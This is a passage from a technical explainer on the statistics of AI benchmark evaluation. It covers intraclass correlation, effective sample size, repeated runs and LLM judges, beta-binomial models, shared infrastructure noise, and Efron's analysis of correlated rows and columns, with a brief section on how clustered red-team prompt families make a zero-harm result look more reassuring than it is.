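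Solving the design effect formula for ρ gives the implied ICC, (design effect − 1)/(average cluster size − 1). *Observed intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters*, a study of Australian general practice, calculates its correlations this way. The values for the two reading tests are rough because the calculation uses the unweighted average number of questions per passage, which overstates the ICC if some passages have many more questions than others.

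RACE-H loses little precision because its questions are only weakly correlated and there are only 3.3 per passage. With 16 questions per passage, as in DROP, the same correlation would raise the ratio from 1.10 to about 1.5.

### Two estimates for DiagnosticIQ

*DiagnosticIQ* has 5,180 questions of its main type, about 44 for each of 118 rules. Their effective sample size is about 130, based on intraclass correlations (ICCs) that range from 0.87 to 0.91 across the models.

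Other results in the same paper suggest that this is too pessimistic. An ICC of 0.9 for single questions would mean that models get nearly every rule either almost entirely right or almost entirely wrong, but only 7.3% of the combinations of rule and model have exactly 0% or 100% accuracy. The standard deviation of accuracy across rules averages 0.22, a variance of about 0.05. For a model with 75% accuracy, the total variance of a right-or-wrong score is 0.19, so rules account for about a quarter of it.

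Confidence intervals computed with each rule as one observation are 3.2 times as wide as those computed with each question as one observation. This similarly suggests a design effect of about 10, an ICC of about 0.2 and an effective sample size of about 500.

The reported 0.9 is probably the reliability of a rule's average score rather than the correlation between single questions. If someone wrote a second set of 44 questions for every rule, the two sets of rule averages would correlate at 44 × 0.2/(1 + 43 × 0.2), or about 0.9. Using 0.9 in the design effect formula therefore counts the cluster size twice.

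The paper's conclusion about the leading models still holds because it rests on a test that uses the rule as its unit. For the top two models, the p-value is 0.51 when the unit is the rule and 0.15 when it is the question. Readers can easily check any reported effective sample size by comparing it with the one implied by intervals computed directly from the clusters.

### Different statistics, different effective sizes

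All the effective sizes above are for an average score. The same data can be worth more or less for another purpose.

*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name particular people, collected 2,400 responses by having four models answer each of 120 prompts five times. The ICC within prompts was 0.258, which gives a design effect of 5.9, so for estimating the overall naming rate the responses were worth 407 independent ones. *Who Gets Named* warns against using this design effect to compare the models. All four answered the same prompts, so differences between prompts largely cancel, and shrinking the sample to 407 would make the comparison look less precise than it is.

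Noonan's subject is another statistic, the cut-off. An evaluator who sets an alarm on a model's scores may want a threshold that 95% of ordinary cases fall below. A threshold estimated from a sample will miss that target slightly, and Noonan derives how much the true proportion below it varies from sample to sample. For n observations in clusters of size m and a target proportion p, the variance in large samples is approximately:

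p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ_I(p)]

This has the same form as before, but ρ_I(p) is the correlation between whether one member of a cluster falls below the cut-off and whether another member does. It can differ from the correlation between their scores, and it changes with the cut-off.

Noonan tested this on 14,041 sentences from 946 documents, with scores from a model that finds names in text. Repeatedly drawing whole documents, about 1,000 sentences at a time, gave these results:

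| Proportion below the cut-off | Correlation ρ_I | Effective size of about 1,000 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.135 | 217 |
| 80% | 0.083 | 326 |
| 90% | 0.037 | 485 |
| 95% | 0.027 | 621 |

Sentences from one document tend to fall on the same side of the median, but whether they fall in the top 5% is much less correlated. The same sample therefore has an effective size almost three times as large for the top-5% cut-off as for the median. Extreme cut-offs can still be hard to estimate, because few observations lie beyond them.

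The ICC of the scores can be zero even when this dependence is present. Noonan constructs pairs of scores between 0 and 1 that are equally likely to be identical or to sum to 1, as 0.3 and 0.7 do. Their correlation is zero, but at the 90% cut-off ρ_I is 0.44 and the variance is 44% higher. The effect was smaller in the 11,873-question set that Noonan used from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test. The ICC within paragraphs was −0.003 for a model's confidence that a question had no answer, but 0.064 for whether that confidence exceeded its 90th percentile.

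The issue arises for statistics such as pass@16 and for correlations, to which Efron's effective sample size of 17 applies. It doesn't arise for plain accuracy, because each score is already a yes-or-no fact. Anyone reporting an effective sample size should therefore always name the statistic it applies to.

### Why the binomial formula is only an approximation

Treating an effective sample size as if it were a real one can mislead. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examines this problem in red-team evaluations, which use adversarial prompts to try to elicit harmful answers. Developers often cite a run with no harmful answers as evidence of safety. But many of the prompts are paraphrases or variants of one template, and a model that refuses one of these will probably refuse the others.

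With an ICC of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 for families of 10 prompts and 3.4 for families of 25, where the effective sample size is only 29% of the number of prompts. Kaur treats using this reduced sample size in a binomial formula as a rough heuristic. The design effect matches the variance of the harm rate, but the probability of seeing no harmful answers depends on the whole distribution.

Suppose that a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts, and an evaluator tests it on 500 prompts in 20 families of 25, with an ICC of 0.1. The probability that the evaluator sees no harm at all depends heavily on the calculation:

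| Calculation | Probability of no harmful answers |
|---|---|
| 500 independent prompts | 0.7% |
| Binomial formula with the effective size of 147 | 23% |
| Beta-binomial model | 8% |

The beta-binomial model gives each family its own harm rate, drawn from a beta distribution with the stated average and correlation. A family of 25 then has an 88% chance of producing no harm, so the chance that all 20 families produce none is 0.88^20, or about 0.08. Ignoring the families makes a result with no harm look far more reassuring than it is, while the effective-size shortcut overcorrects. The beta-binomial answer still depends on the choice of a beta distribution, since harm rates could follow a different distribution with the same ICC.

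Kaur recommends reporting the exact binomial interval for the actual number of prompts alongside an interval from a model that includes the clustering. Noonan similarly warns that, for estimated cut-offs, substituting an effective sample size into a formula for independent data does not guarantee the stated coverage. Noonan's own guarantee holds under any dependence within clusters. For clusters of equal size, its sample size is the number of clusters, which would be 10 in the constructed benchmark.

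These formulas apply only once the unit of counting is clear. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports harmful responses on 4 of 328 prompts. If the prompts are independent, the 95% interval for the proportion of prompts with harmful responses is 0.33% to 3.09%. But the developers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses, so readers cannot calculate how often a single response is harmful, which is the rate users would experience.

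## What repeated samples from one model add

Evaluators often sample several answers to each item, such as the five responses to every Claude 2 prompt. The extra samples reduce only the part of the standard error that comes from variation among the model's answers to the same item, so they help more when that part is larger.

### Independent for one item, correlated across items

Repeated runs of one item are independent when the item's success rate is known. If a model is known to solve an item 80% of the time, each new run has an 80% chance of success, whatever happened on earlier runs. The correlation of 0.5 between two runs of one item in the constructed benchmark applies when the item's success rate is unknown.

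Two runs on the same item are conditionally independent, meaning that the first result doesn't help predict the second if the item's success rate is already known. When an item is drawn at random and its success rate is unknown, the first result does help, because it is evidence of how easy the item is. The covariance between two runs equals the variance of the success rates across items, 0.09 + 0.03 = 0.12, so the probability that both runs succeed is 0.6² + 0.12 = 0.48. The chance of a correct answer on a random item is 60% before any runs, rises to 0.48/0.6 = 80% after one correct answer, and falls to 30% after one wrong answer.

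For a claim about the same items, it is enough that runs are independent given the item. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, holds its tasks fixed and resamples the three runs of each, which gives a 95% interval of 0.305 to 0.326 for the overall score. With only three runs per task, this interval is about 18% too narrow, for the reason Hesterberg gives. A claim about new items has to account for the correlation between runs of the same item.

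If the constructed benchmark had 100 templates with one item each, the items would be independent. Pooling all 1,600 answers as if they were independent would give a standard error of 1.2 points. The correct method is to average the 16 runs of each item and treat the 100 averages as the data. Their variance of 0.1275 includes the differences between items and the remaining noise from the runs, and it gives the standard error of 3.6 points found earlier for independent items. The mean score is the same either way, as long as every item has the same number of runs.

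The error can be larger in practice. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran GPT-5 with web search 64 times on each of the 26 hardest questions in GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. The model answered 44.2% correctly, and the correlation between runs of one question was 0.63. The paper's formula for confidence intervals pools all the answers, which gives a standard error of 1.2 points. Another formula in the paper separates the variance between questions from the variance between runs, and gives 7.8 points.

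Averaging each item's score over repeated runs does not remove the correlation between items from the same template. With ten templates of ten items each, the mean of the 100 items' averages still needs a standard error clustered by template.

### How much extra runs help

Miller works through a case in which success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance of the success rates is then 1/12. A single answer to an item with success rate x has variance x(1 − x), which averages 1/6 over all items. With K runs per item, the variance of an item's average score is:

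1/12 + 1/(6K) = 1/4 × (1 + 2/K)/3

Two runs reduce the variance by a third compared with one run, and four runs reduce it by half. No number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the 1/12 remains.

The table compares this case with two versions of the constructed benchmark, both for a claim about new templates.

| Runs per item | Uniform difficulty: variance remaining | 10 templates of 10 items: SE | 100 templates of 1 item: SE |
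|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10.2 points | 4.9 points |
| 2 | 67% | 9.9 points | 4.2 points |
| 4 | 50% | 9.8 points | 3.9 points |
| 16 | 38% | 9.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Unlimited | 33% | 9.6 points | 3.5 points |

With ten templates, fifteen extra runs of every item reduce the standard error by only half a point, because most of the error comes from differences between templates. With 100 templates, the same runs reduce it by about a quarter, and most of that gain comes from the first few. Miller advises adding runs until the run variance divided by K is much smaller than the variance between items.

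For a fixed number of answers, using more items with fewer runs of each gives a lower standard error. Mustahsan and colleagues show that the run term depends only on the total number of answers, while the item term shrinks as the number of items grows. In their example, the standard error is 68% lower with 400 answers from 100 items than with 400 answers from 10 items. In the constructed benchmark, one answer from each of 1,600 templates would give a standard error of 1.2 points, compared with 9.7 for the actual design.

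New items take work to write, however, and an evaluator who has used every available item can only add runs. Running at least some items twice is also useful, because one run per item gives a valid standard error but doesn't show how much of it comes from the model's inconsistency. That inconsistency can matter even on a large benchmark. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks from three models and found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run.

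Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce this noise. In a true-or-false test with evenly spread success rates, a model at temperature zero always gives its more likely answer. Every item then scores 0 or 1, and the variance between items triples from 1/12 to 1/4. This equals the total variance of a single run at the original temperature, so the evaluator gains nothing, and extra runs can no longer reduce the variance. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found a similar trade-off on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. At a temperature of 0.8, most of the noise in comparisons between models came from the runs, and at 0.2 most came from the questions, but the total was about the same. Runs may also differ at temperature zero, where Bjarnason and colleagues still found standard deviations above 1.5 points.

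For multiple-choice questions that a model answers immediately with a single letter, Miller suggests using the model's probability for the correct letter as the score. This removes the run variance, as averaging an unlimited number of runs would.

### Ten ratings worth fewer than two

The same limit applies when a language model acts as a judge and rates each item repeatedly. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven open-weight models whether candidate answers agreed with reference answers. Human labels served as the true verdicts. The study used 150 items from VerifyBench, about half with correct candidate answers, and 100 from a harder version with fewer correct answers. Each model rated every item ten times under each of three prompts, giving 52,500 judgments. One prompt was the benchmark's own, one also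 asked how difficult the item was, and one left out the reference answer.

Zhang and Martinez measured the correlation between ratings (ρ) separately for correct and incorrect answers, so that the difference between the two groups would not inflate it. On the balanced VerifyBench items, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 across the 21 combinations of model and prompt. By the design effect formula, ten ratings of one item were equivalent to 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. More ratings would hardly help, since the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ. For the least correlated model under the benchmark's own prompt, doubling the ratings to 20 would raise the effective number only from 1.81 to 1.89.

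These are extrapolations from ten ratings, and the study covers one kind of task. But the result is similar in the constructed benchmark, where 16 runs of an item with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.9 independent answers.

The correlations are consistent with repeated ratings being independent draws around a stable rate for each item, although Zhang and Martinez interpret them as evidence against this assumption. Items with different acceptance rates would produce the same pattern even if the ratings of each item were independent, and Zhang and Martinez's own improved model assumes this independence. Their data do contradict the stronger assumption that ratings are independent once the true label is known, which would require all correct answers to be equally easy to recognise and all incorrect ones equally easy to reject.

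A common method for estimating a judge's error rates without human labels makes the stronger assumption. In all 42 settings across the two sets of items, the method underestimated the total error rate, and its 95% interval for the rate of wrongly accepted answers missed the value based on human labels. The method treats consistency as accuracy, even when a judge makes the same mistake ten times.

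Majority voting also adds little when ratings are highly correlated. In simulations with uncorrelated ratings, a majority vote over ten ratings classified 99.6% of items correctly, compared with 86% for a single rating. With a correlation of 0.9, both methods classified about 86.5% correctly.

The intraclass correlation between runs depends partly on how much the items differ in difficulty, so it is an imperfect measure of an agent's reliability. Mustahsan and colleagues treat a high correlation as a sign of a reliable agent, and argue that an improvement in accuracy is trustworthy only if the correlation improves too. But an agent that solves every item 90% of the time has a correlation of zero, and is still clearly better than one that always solves the same half of the items. The higher the correlation, the less repeated runs help and the more the evaluator needs additional items. On the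 26 GAIA questions, 64 runs reduced the standard error from 4.9 to 2.7 points for GPT-4o, which had a correlation of 0.30, and from 9.7 to 7.8 points for GPT-5, which had a correlation of 0.63.

### Repeats in a comparison of two models

Extra runs help much more when the aim is to compare two models. Wang separates data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from sampling different answers to the same question. Pairing the scores by question usually cancels much of the data noise but not the prediction noise, because the two models' answers to a question are separate random draws, so their run-to-run variances add.

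Suppose a second model is tested on the version with 100 templates of one item each. It has the same variances as the first model, and the two models' success rates correlate at 0.75 across items. The variance of the difference between their success rates is 2 × 0.12 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.06, and the run variance of the difference is 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.24. With one run per item, the standard error of the gap between their scores is √(0.30/100), or 5.5 points. With 16 runs per item, it falls to √((0.06 + 0.015)/100), or 2.7 points. The standard error of a single model's score falls less with the same increase in runs, from 4.9 points to 3.6.

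The ratio in this example matches what Wang found on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, using about 1,000 answers per problem from each model. In paired comparisons, prediction noise typically contributed about twice the standard error that data noise did, and so about four times the variance. Wang attributes the small data noise to developers training their models on similar data with similar methods.

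Repeated samples help even more when the models being compared are closely related. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, a saved version of a model, on SWE-bench Verified. Data noise contributed a standard error about a sixth as large as prediction noise did, so averaging 36 answers per task would cut the total standard error by about three quarters. Wang instead averaged scores over five consecutive checkpoints, which raised the gap between the runs from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors. That average describes a stretch of training rather than any single checkpoint.

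Wang's analysis leaves out clusters, and clustering can limit the gain from repeated runs. If each model is better on different templates, the gap between them varies by template, and repeated runs cannot reduce that variation. In the original design with ten templates, again with a correlation of 0.75 at both levels, 16 runs reduce the standard error of the gap only from 8.4 to 6.9 points.

Estimating data noise from a few runs requires a correction. Two equally good models will have different averages on most items by chance, and this looks like a real difference in which items are hard for each model. The correction subtracts the run variance divided by K, the number of runs per item, from the variance of the item averages. Without it, Wang's estimates of the data variance on MATH500 were off by around 70% with five answers per question, even with 2,000 resampled questions. The correction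 is needed only to separate data noise from run noise. The standard error of the score should include both, so it uses the uncorrected variance of the item averages.

A gap that becomes significant after many runs may still make no practical difference. In Wang's example, one model answers each true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time and another does so 61% of the time, yet both would score 100% with a majority vote over enough of their own answers.

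### Overdispersion and the beta-binomial model

If every item had the same success rate μ, the number of correct answers in K runs would follow a binomial distribution, with variance Kμ(1 − μ). Real counts usually vary more than this, which statisticians call overdispersion. The beta-binomial model applies here as it did to families of red-team prompts, with each item's success rate drawn from a beta distribution with mean μ and a concentration κ:

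variance of the number correct = Kμ(1 − μ) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ], where ρ = 1/(κ + 1)

The term in brackets is the design effect again, with runs in place of items. When κ is large, all the success rates are close to μ and the model reduces to the binomial. When κ is small, most success rates are near 0 or 1.

In the constructed benchmark, runs of the same item have a correlation of 0.5, which corresponds to κ = 1. If the items' success rates follow a beta distribution, the model will answer about 22% of items correctly on all 16 runs and 8% incorrectly on all 16. If every item instead had a success rate of 0.6, the model would answer fewer than one item in 3,000 correctly on all 16 runs. Wang found that a beta distribution with κ = 1 fits the success rates on several benchmarks well, but not on multiple-choice tests where a model is close to guessing.

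Researchers also use the beta-binomial to allow for variation that ability and difficulty do not explain. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek add a concentration parameter for this variation to a Rasch model, which predicts each agent's chance of success on each task from one number for the agent's ability and one for the task's difficulty. The extra parameter markedly improved the fit on both AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, and Toolathlon, which tests how well agents use software tools. The ranking of agents hardly changed (correlation of at least 0.995), but standard methods substantially underestimated the uncertainty, including in comparisons between pairs of agents.

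Such a result can occur even if the runs do not influence one another. An agent may be better at one task than its overall ability suggests, in which case each run on that task is more likely to succeed than the Rasch model predicts. The number of successes alone is not enough to distinguish this from dependence between runs.

A study of software vulnerabilities suggests that the first explanation accounts for at least part of the effect. Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026), in *HoF-Bench*, had ten models search for 95 known vulnerabilities, with four passes under each of two conditions. They compared statistical models by how well they predicted held-out results, on a logarithmic scale. With the basic Rasch model, the beta-binomial beat the binomial by 155 points. When they let some vulnerabilities separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others, the advantage fell to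 105. A better description of the items had therefore removed about a third of the apparent overdispersion. (Simecek and colleagues describe a small κ as meaning that passes agree less than independent ones would. It means that they agree more.)

An analyst who needs only the standard error of a mean score does not need the beta-binomial, because the variance of the item averages already includes any overdispersion. The beta-binomial is more useful for estimating judges' error rates or probabilities such as that of a run of no failures. On the balanced VerifyBench items, replacing the binomial with a beta-binomial raised the coverage of Zhang and Martinez's intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers from zero to 90%.

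### Runs that share more than the item

The analysis so far assumes that an item's runs are independent given its success rate. One common way to break this assumption is to collect answers through a cache, which stores a model's responses to save time and money. Dai, Jia and colleagues (2025) explain in *Statistical Independence Aware Caching for LLM Workflows* that a typical cache keeps one response for each prompt and returns it whenever the prompt is repeated. Sixteen "runs" of an item would then all be copies of one answer.

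Averaging within items prevents this error when the claim is about new items. In the version with 100 independent items, each item average would be 0 or 1, and the standard error would be 4.9 points, which is correct for a single run. When the claim is about the same items, averaging does not help, because the copies never differ. The estimated run variance and the standard error are then both zero, although a truly new run would shift the score by about 3.5 points.

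A better-designed cache stores a sequence of independent responses, but repeating the evaluation can still replay that sequence. In one of Dai and colleagues' experiments, the second pass reproduced the first exactly and cost nothing. Such a replay is useful for debugging but adds no evidence about the model.

Dependence across items is harder to handle because averaging within items does not reveal it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's responses between August and early September 2025. A model evaluated entirely during such a fault could score too low on many items at once. Suppose day-to-day conditions shift the constructed benchmark's mean score with a standard deviation of 1 point. For a claim about the same 100 items, running everything on one day raises the standard error from 0.9 to 1.3 points.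 Spreading the runs evenly over four days reduces it to 1.0.

A change of model version has a similar effect. If a provider updates a model halfway through an evaluation, the average score combines runs from two versions and does not measure the performance of either. Lin warns that providers may update models silently, and recommends recording the model version and the date of every query.

Agents that write and run programs also share a test environment. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that up to 6% of tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, failed because of errors in the containers that ran them. The score was 6 points higher with no limits on computing resources than with strictly enforced limits. Averaging repeated runs under the same limit cannot remove its effect, because every run shares it. The limits in Terminal-Bench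 4.0 have since been recalibrated with the same method, which reduced timeouts and errors.

Anthropic also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, but did not measure the effect. The variation was probably because the model responded more slowly when traffic was heavy. Anthropic recommends running evaluations at several times and on several days.

Some measures of consistency don't detect these shared shifts. *PhysDesignBench* reports a form of intraclass correlation that ignores differences between the average scores of complete runs, so it would not change if every task scored 5 points lower on one run. The paper therefore also reports how much the overall score varies from run to run, which would reveal the drop.

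## Efron's result on correlated rows and columns, applied to benchmark scores

Items can be correlated because they share a template, and runs or models because they share a fault, a provider or training data. When a score matrix may contain both kinds of correlation, they are hard to tell apart, because correlation among the rows changes the apparent correlation among the columns, and vice versa. Efron worked out this effect for gene data in his 2009 paper on microarrays.

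The data came from the "Cardio" study of 63 people, 44 of them healthy and 19 with cardiovascular disease. Each row is a gene and each column is one person's microarray. Genes work together, so the rows are bound to be correlated. The columns come from different people and should be independent, but arrays 31 and 32 had a correlation of 0.805 across the 20,426 genes. This correlation was only just significant as evidence against independence, although it looks overwhelming.

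### How correlated rows imitate correlated columns

Efron starts by centring the matrix, which means subtracting row and column means until every row and every column averages zero. Suppose four models answer four items, two from template A and two from template B, and each model gets the same score on both items of a template. After centring, the scores might look like this:

| Item | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
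|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 3 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| A, second | 3 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| B, first | −3 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| B, second | −3 | −1 | 2 | 2 |

With only two templates, A and B, the centred data reduce to one number for each model, which is how much better it did on A than on B. Any two columns therefore have a correlation of exactly 1 or −1, even if the models have nothing to do with each other. The correlation is 1 if both models did relatively well on the same template, and −1 if they did relatively well on different ones.

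Theorem 1 in Efron's paper makes this general. Take a centred matrix X with m rows and n columns. The covariance of two columns is the average, over the rows, of the product of their entries. The covariance of two rows is the same kind of average over the columns. The theorem states that the n² column covariances and the m² row covariances have the same mean, which is zero, and the same variance. (Both sets include the covariance of each column or row with itself.)

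The proof is short:

1. Adding up all the column covariances gives the same result as squaring each row's total, adding up the squares and dividing by m. Every row total is zero, so the column covariances add up to zero. The same argument with column totals works for the row covariances.
2. Since both means are zero, each variance is just the average of the squared covariances. The column covariances are the entries of X′X/m, where X′ is X with rows and columns exchanged. Their squares average to trace(X′XX′X)/(m²n²), where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.
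3. The row covariances are the entries of XX′/n, and their squares average to trace(XX′XX′)/(m²n²). Moving the first factor of a product to the end leaves its trace unchanged, so the two averages are equal.

In the example, the column covariances range from −6 to 9, and every row covariance is either 4.5 or −4.5. Both sets have a mean of zero and a variance of 20.25.

The typical size of the correlations between columns is therefore no evidence about whether the columns are dependent. For the 44 healthy people, Efron also scaled every row and column to a variance of 1, which turns the covariances into correlations. The correlations between arrays then had a standard deviation of 0.283, or 0.241 excluding each array's correlation of 1 with itself. Correlated genes alone could have produced that figure or any other. Likewise, a wide spread of correlations between models on a leaderboard may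 come only from items that share templates.

### Why 20,426 genes count as 17

Theorem 2 measures how much precision the correlated rows cost. It assumes a matrix normal distribution, in which all the entries are normally distributed and the covariance of any two of them is a product:

covariance of (row i, column j) with (row i′, column j′) = Σ(i, i′) × Δ(j, j′)

The factor from Σ depends only on the two rows, and the factor from Δ depends only on the two columns. If two genes have a correlation of 0.4 and two arrays have a correlation of 0.5, the first gene's value on the first array has a correlation of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 with the second gene's value on the second array.

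Efron defines the total correlation, α, as the root mean square of the correlations between all pairs of different rows. According to the theorem, the estimated covariances between columns are as precise as they would be with this many independent rows:

effective number of rows = m / [1 + (m − 1)α²]

The estimate of α for the Cardio data is 0.241, so α² is 0.0581 and the bracket is about 1,187. Dividing 20,426 by 1,187 gives an effective number of 17.2. Measuring more genes would barely raise it, because it cannot exceed 1/α², which is also about 17.2.

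The formula is the usual design effect applied to products, so it uses the average squared correlation between rows instead of the average correlation. When every row is scaled to a variance of 1, the estimated covariance of two independent columns is an average of m products, one from each row. If two rows have a correlation of ρ, their products have a correlation of ρ², because each of the two columns contributes a factor of ρ.

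A correlation estimated from 17.2 independent pairs has a standard error of about 1/√17.2, or 0.241, when the true correlation is zero. This equals the observed spread of the correlations between arrays, as it must under Theorem 1, so Efron looked for outliers instead. He compared each of the 946 correlations between healthy people's arrays with what 17.2 independent pairs would produce. Allowing for a tenth of the findings to be false, seven correlations were significant, including the 0.805. All seven were 0.723 or higher and involved arrays 27 to 32. Under a simpler normal approximation, the threshold rose to 0.780 and two of the seven were no longer significant.

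The figure of 17.2 reproduces the variance of the estimated correlations but not their whole distribution. Efron also tried a statistic that measures the share of total variation explained by the strongest single pattern in the data. This statistic was noticeably smaller in simulations with 17.2 independent rows than in simulations with 20,426 correlated rows, so using 17.2 independent rows as a shortcut exaggerated the evidence against independent arrays. An effective sample size put into a binomial formula has the same weakness, as the red-team example showed.

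The formula can still be a good working approximation. Cosgrove, Gardner and Kolaczyk (2010), in *On the Choice and Number of Microarrays for Transcriptional Regulatory Network Inference*, used it in reverse to calculate how many independent experiments a collection of 376 experiments on *E. coli* bacteria was worth for estimating correlations between 4,298 genes, and got 14.66. They then searched for pairs of genes in which one regulates the other, setting the expected share of false findings at 20%, and checked the results against a database of known interactions. With a sample size of 376, they found 244,460 links, of which 98% were false by that check. With 14.66, they found 243, of which 33% were false. On a second, smaller dataset, the expected and observed error rates did not match well.

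Cosgrove and colleagues also calculated the effective number of genes and again got 14.66. By Theorem 1, the two effective numbers must agree when they are calculated from the correlations observed in the matrix. Both equal one divided by the mean squared correlation, which is the same for rows and columns. The effective numbers of items and models calculated from one benchmark matrix will also agree, so an analyst cannot conclude from this agreement that both the items and the models are dependent.

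The effective number from the same plug-in calculation can never exceed the number of columns minus one. With 16 runs, it is at most 15, even for a thousand independent items. Efron's estimate of α removes most of this error by subtracting the variance that comes from having few columns.

### The effective size of a mean is a different number

The variance of a mean depends on the average correlation between items, but Efron's formula uses the average squared correlation, so it is not valid for computing the standard error of a benchmark score.

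A benchmark might have 1,000 items in ten clusters of 100, with a correlation of 0.1 between items in the same cluster and none between clusters. The design effect for the mean is then 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, which gives an effective sample size of about 92. For a correlation between two columns, the design effect is only 1 + 99 × 0.1² = 1.99, and the effective sample size is about 503. Using 503 for the mean would give a standard error less than half the correct size.

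| Rows of the matrix | Effective size for a mean | Effective size for a correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items, clusters of 100, correlation 0.1 | 92 | 503 |
| 100 items, templates of 10, correlation 0.71 | 14 | 18 |
| 20,426 genes, correlations averaging zero, α = 0.241 | 20,426 | 17 |

The second row uses the correlation between item scores in the constructed benchmark. The two figures are close in that row because squaring a number near 1 changes it little. Their order reverses in the last row because positive and negative correlations cancel in an average but not in an average of squares, so neither figure can safely replace the other.

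Geneticists also use the average correlation when they need a mean. *Reduced Detection of Human Orphan Gene Transcripts in Disease Tissue* compares the average change in a set of 1,538 gene transcripts with that in a control set. With an estimated average correlation of 0.185, the variance of the set's average is 285 times what it would be if the transcripts were independent, so the effective sample size is 5.4. According to the paper, this correlation may be an overestimate because it is based on few samples. If every pair had a correlation of exactly 0.185, Efron's formula would give an effective sample size of 29.

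An analyst also cannot recover the right figure for a mean by averaging the correlations in a centred matrix, because centring forces the covariances to average zero, whatever they were before (the first step of Theorem 1). Hoff (2015), in *Limitations on detecting row covariance in the presence of column covariance*, describes the underlying problem for normal data. If all the rows in a column shift by the same random amount, the shift is indistinguishable from a difference between column means. On a benchmark, a random disturbance that lowers one run by five points on every item changes only that run's average, and centring removes it. Cluster labels avoid part of the problem because they let an analyst compare items from one template with items from other templates.

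### Models as columns

Benchmark scores can be arranged in Efron's framework in two ways, each suited to a different question. The first makes each item a row and each model a column. This layout is useful for checking whether models succeed and fail on the same items, for example before treating the verdicts of several judge models as independent.

In this arrangement, correlated items make the estimated correlation between models less precise. With the 1,000 clustered items above, the correlation between two unrelated models has a standard error of 0.045 rather than 0.032. The standard error increases more when items within a cluster are more strongly correlated. If 100 items come from ten templates and items from the same template have a correlation of 0.71, the standard error is 0.23 instead of 0.10. About one in twenty unrelated pairs would then have a correlation above 0.46 or below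 -0.46. A leaderboard of 50 unrelated models has 1,225 pairs, so about 60 would fall outside that range by chance.

Correlation between items has a narrower meaning here than in the earlier calculations of effective sample size. Subtracting each item's mean score over the models removes the item's general difficulty and leaves how far each model scored above or below that mean. Two items are then correlated if models that score above average on one tend to do so on the other, perhaps because they have learned a method that solves both.

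An intraclass correlation calculated from one model's scores should not go into the formula when the purpose is to compare models, because it also includes difficulty that all models share. A template could be equally hard for every model and produce a large intraclass correlation without making the comparison less precise. It is a worse mistake to use a correlation calculated after centring for a claim about new templates, because the standard error for that claim has to include differences in difficulty between templates, and centring removes them.

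### Items as columns

A bootstrap that resamples single items treats the items as independent, just as the usual methods for gene data treat the arrays as independent. To check that assumption in Efron's framework, the analyst has to transpose the matrix so that models are rows and items are columns. The evidence about whether two items are correlated then comes from the models, and correlation between models makes that evidence less precise.

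If a leaderboard has 50 models with a total correlation of 0.5, its effective sample size is 50/(1 + 49 × 0.25), or about 3.8 independent models. Adding more models with the same total correlation would never raise this above 4. With four independent pairs of normally distributed scores and no true correlation, every sample correlation from −1 to 1 is equally likely. The observed correlation between two items is then almost worthless as evidence, and an analyst who grouped items by such correlations would find clusters that do not exist.

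Adding models can even lower the effective number. In an example from Cosgrove and colleagues, two samples with a correlation of 0.25 are worth 1.88 independent samples. Adding a third sample that has a correlation of 0.75 with both lowers the effective number to 1.67. In their bacterial data, 104 well-chosen experiments had an effective number of 28.87, about twice that of the full 376. Similarly, a leaderboard that includes ten versions of one company's model may provide less information about items than a shorter list of more varied models.

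Subtracting the item means lets an analyst measure the remaining correlation between items accurately, but it removes the part of the correlation that matters most for a claim about new templates. Suppose all 50 models correlate at 0.5 because the same items are hard for all of them. The subtraction removes this shared difficulty, so the correlation between models becomes −1/49 and the effective number of models rises to 49. But shared difficulty is also the main reason items from one template have similar scores.

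Source labels offer a better solution. An intraclass correlation averages over all pairs of items within templates, so its precision depends mainly on the number of templates. With enough templates, it can be estimated from one model's scores, so the correlation between models does not affect the estimate.

### Runs of one model

Neither problem arises when the columns are independent runs of a single model. Write the score on item i in run k as

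score = pᵢ + eᵢₖ

where pᵢ is the model's success rate on the item and eᵢₖ is the deviation of that run from it. All the resemblance between items of one template is in the success rates. Since pᵢ is the same in every run, subtracting the item's mean removes it. The deviations that remain are independent from run to run, and independent from item to item within a run. The total correlation is therefore zero, and m items count as m.

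Without this subtraction, the runs would appear strongly dependent. In the constructed benchmark, two runs have a correlation of 0.5 across items only because the same items are easy for both. Similarly, the correlation between Cardio arrays 31 and 32 fell from 0.917 to 0.805 when Efron standardised the data, because some genes have unusually high or low levels in everyone.

Subtracting means estimated from K runs leaves a negative correlation between the runs, equal on average to −1/(K − 1), or −0.07 for 16 runs. A correlation between two runs clearly above this suggests that they shared something besides the items, such as a cache or a fault that affected certain kinds of task.

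The zero correlation applies only to the run noise. The ten templates differ in difficulty, so the standard error for new templates is still 9.7 points.

### Items that every run passes

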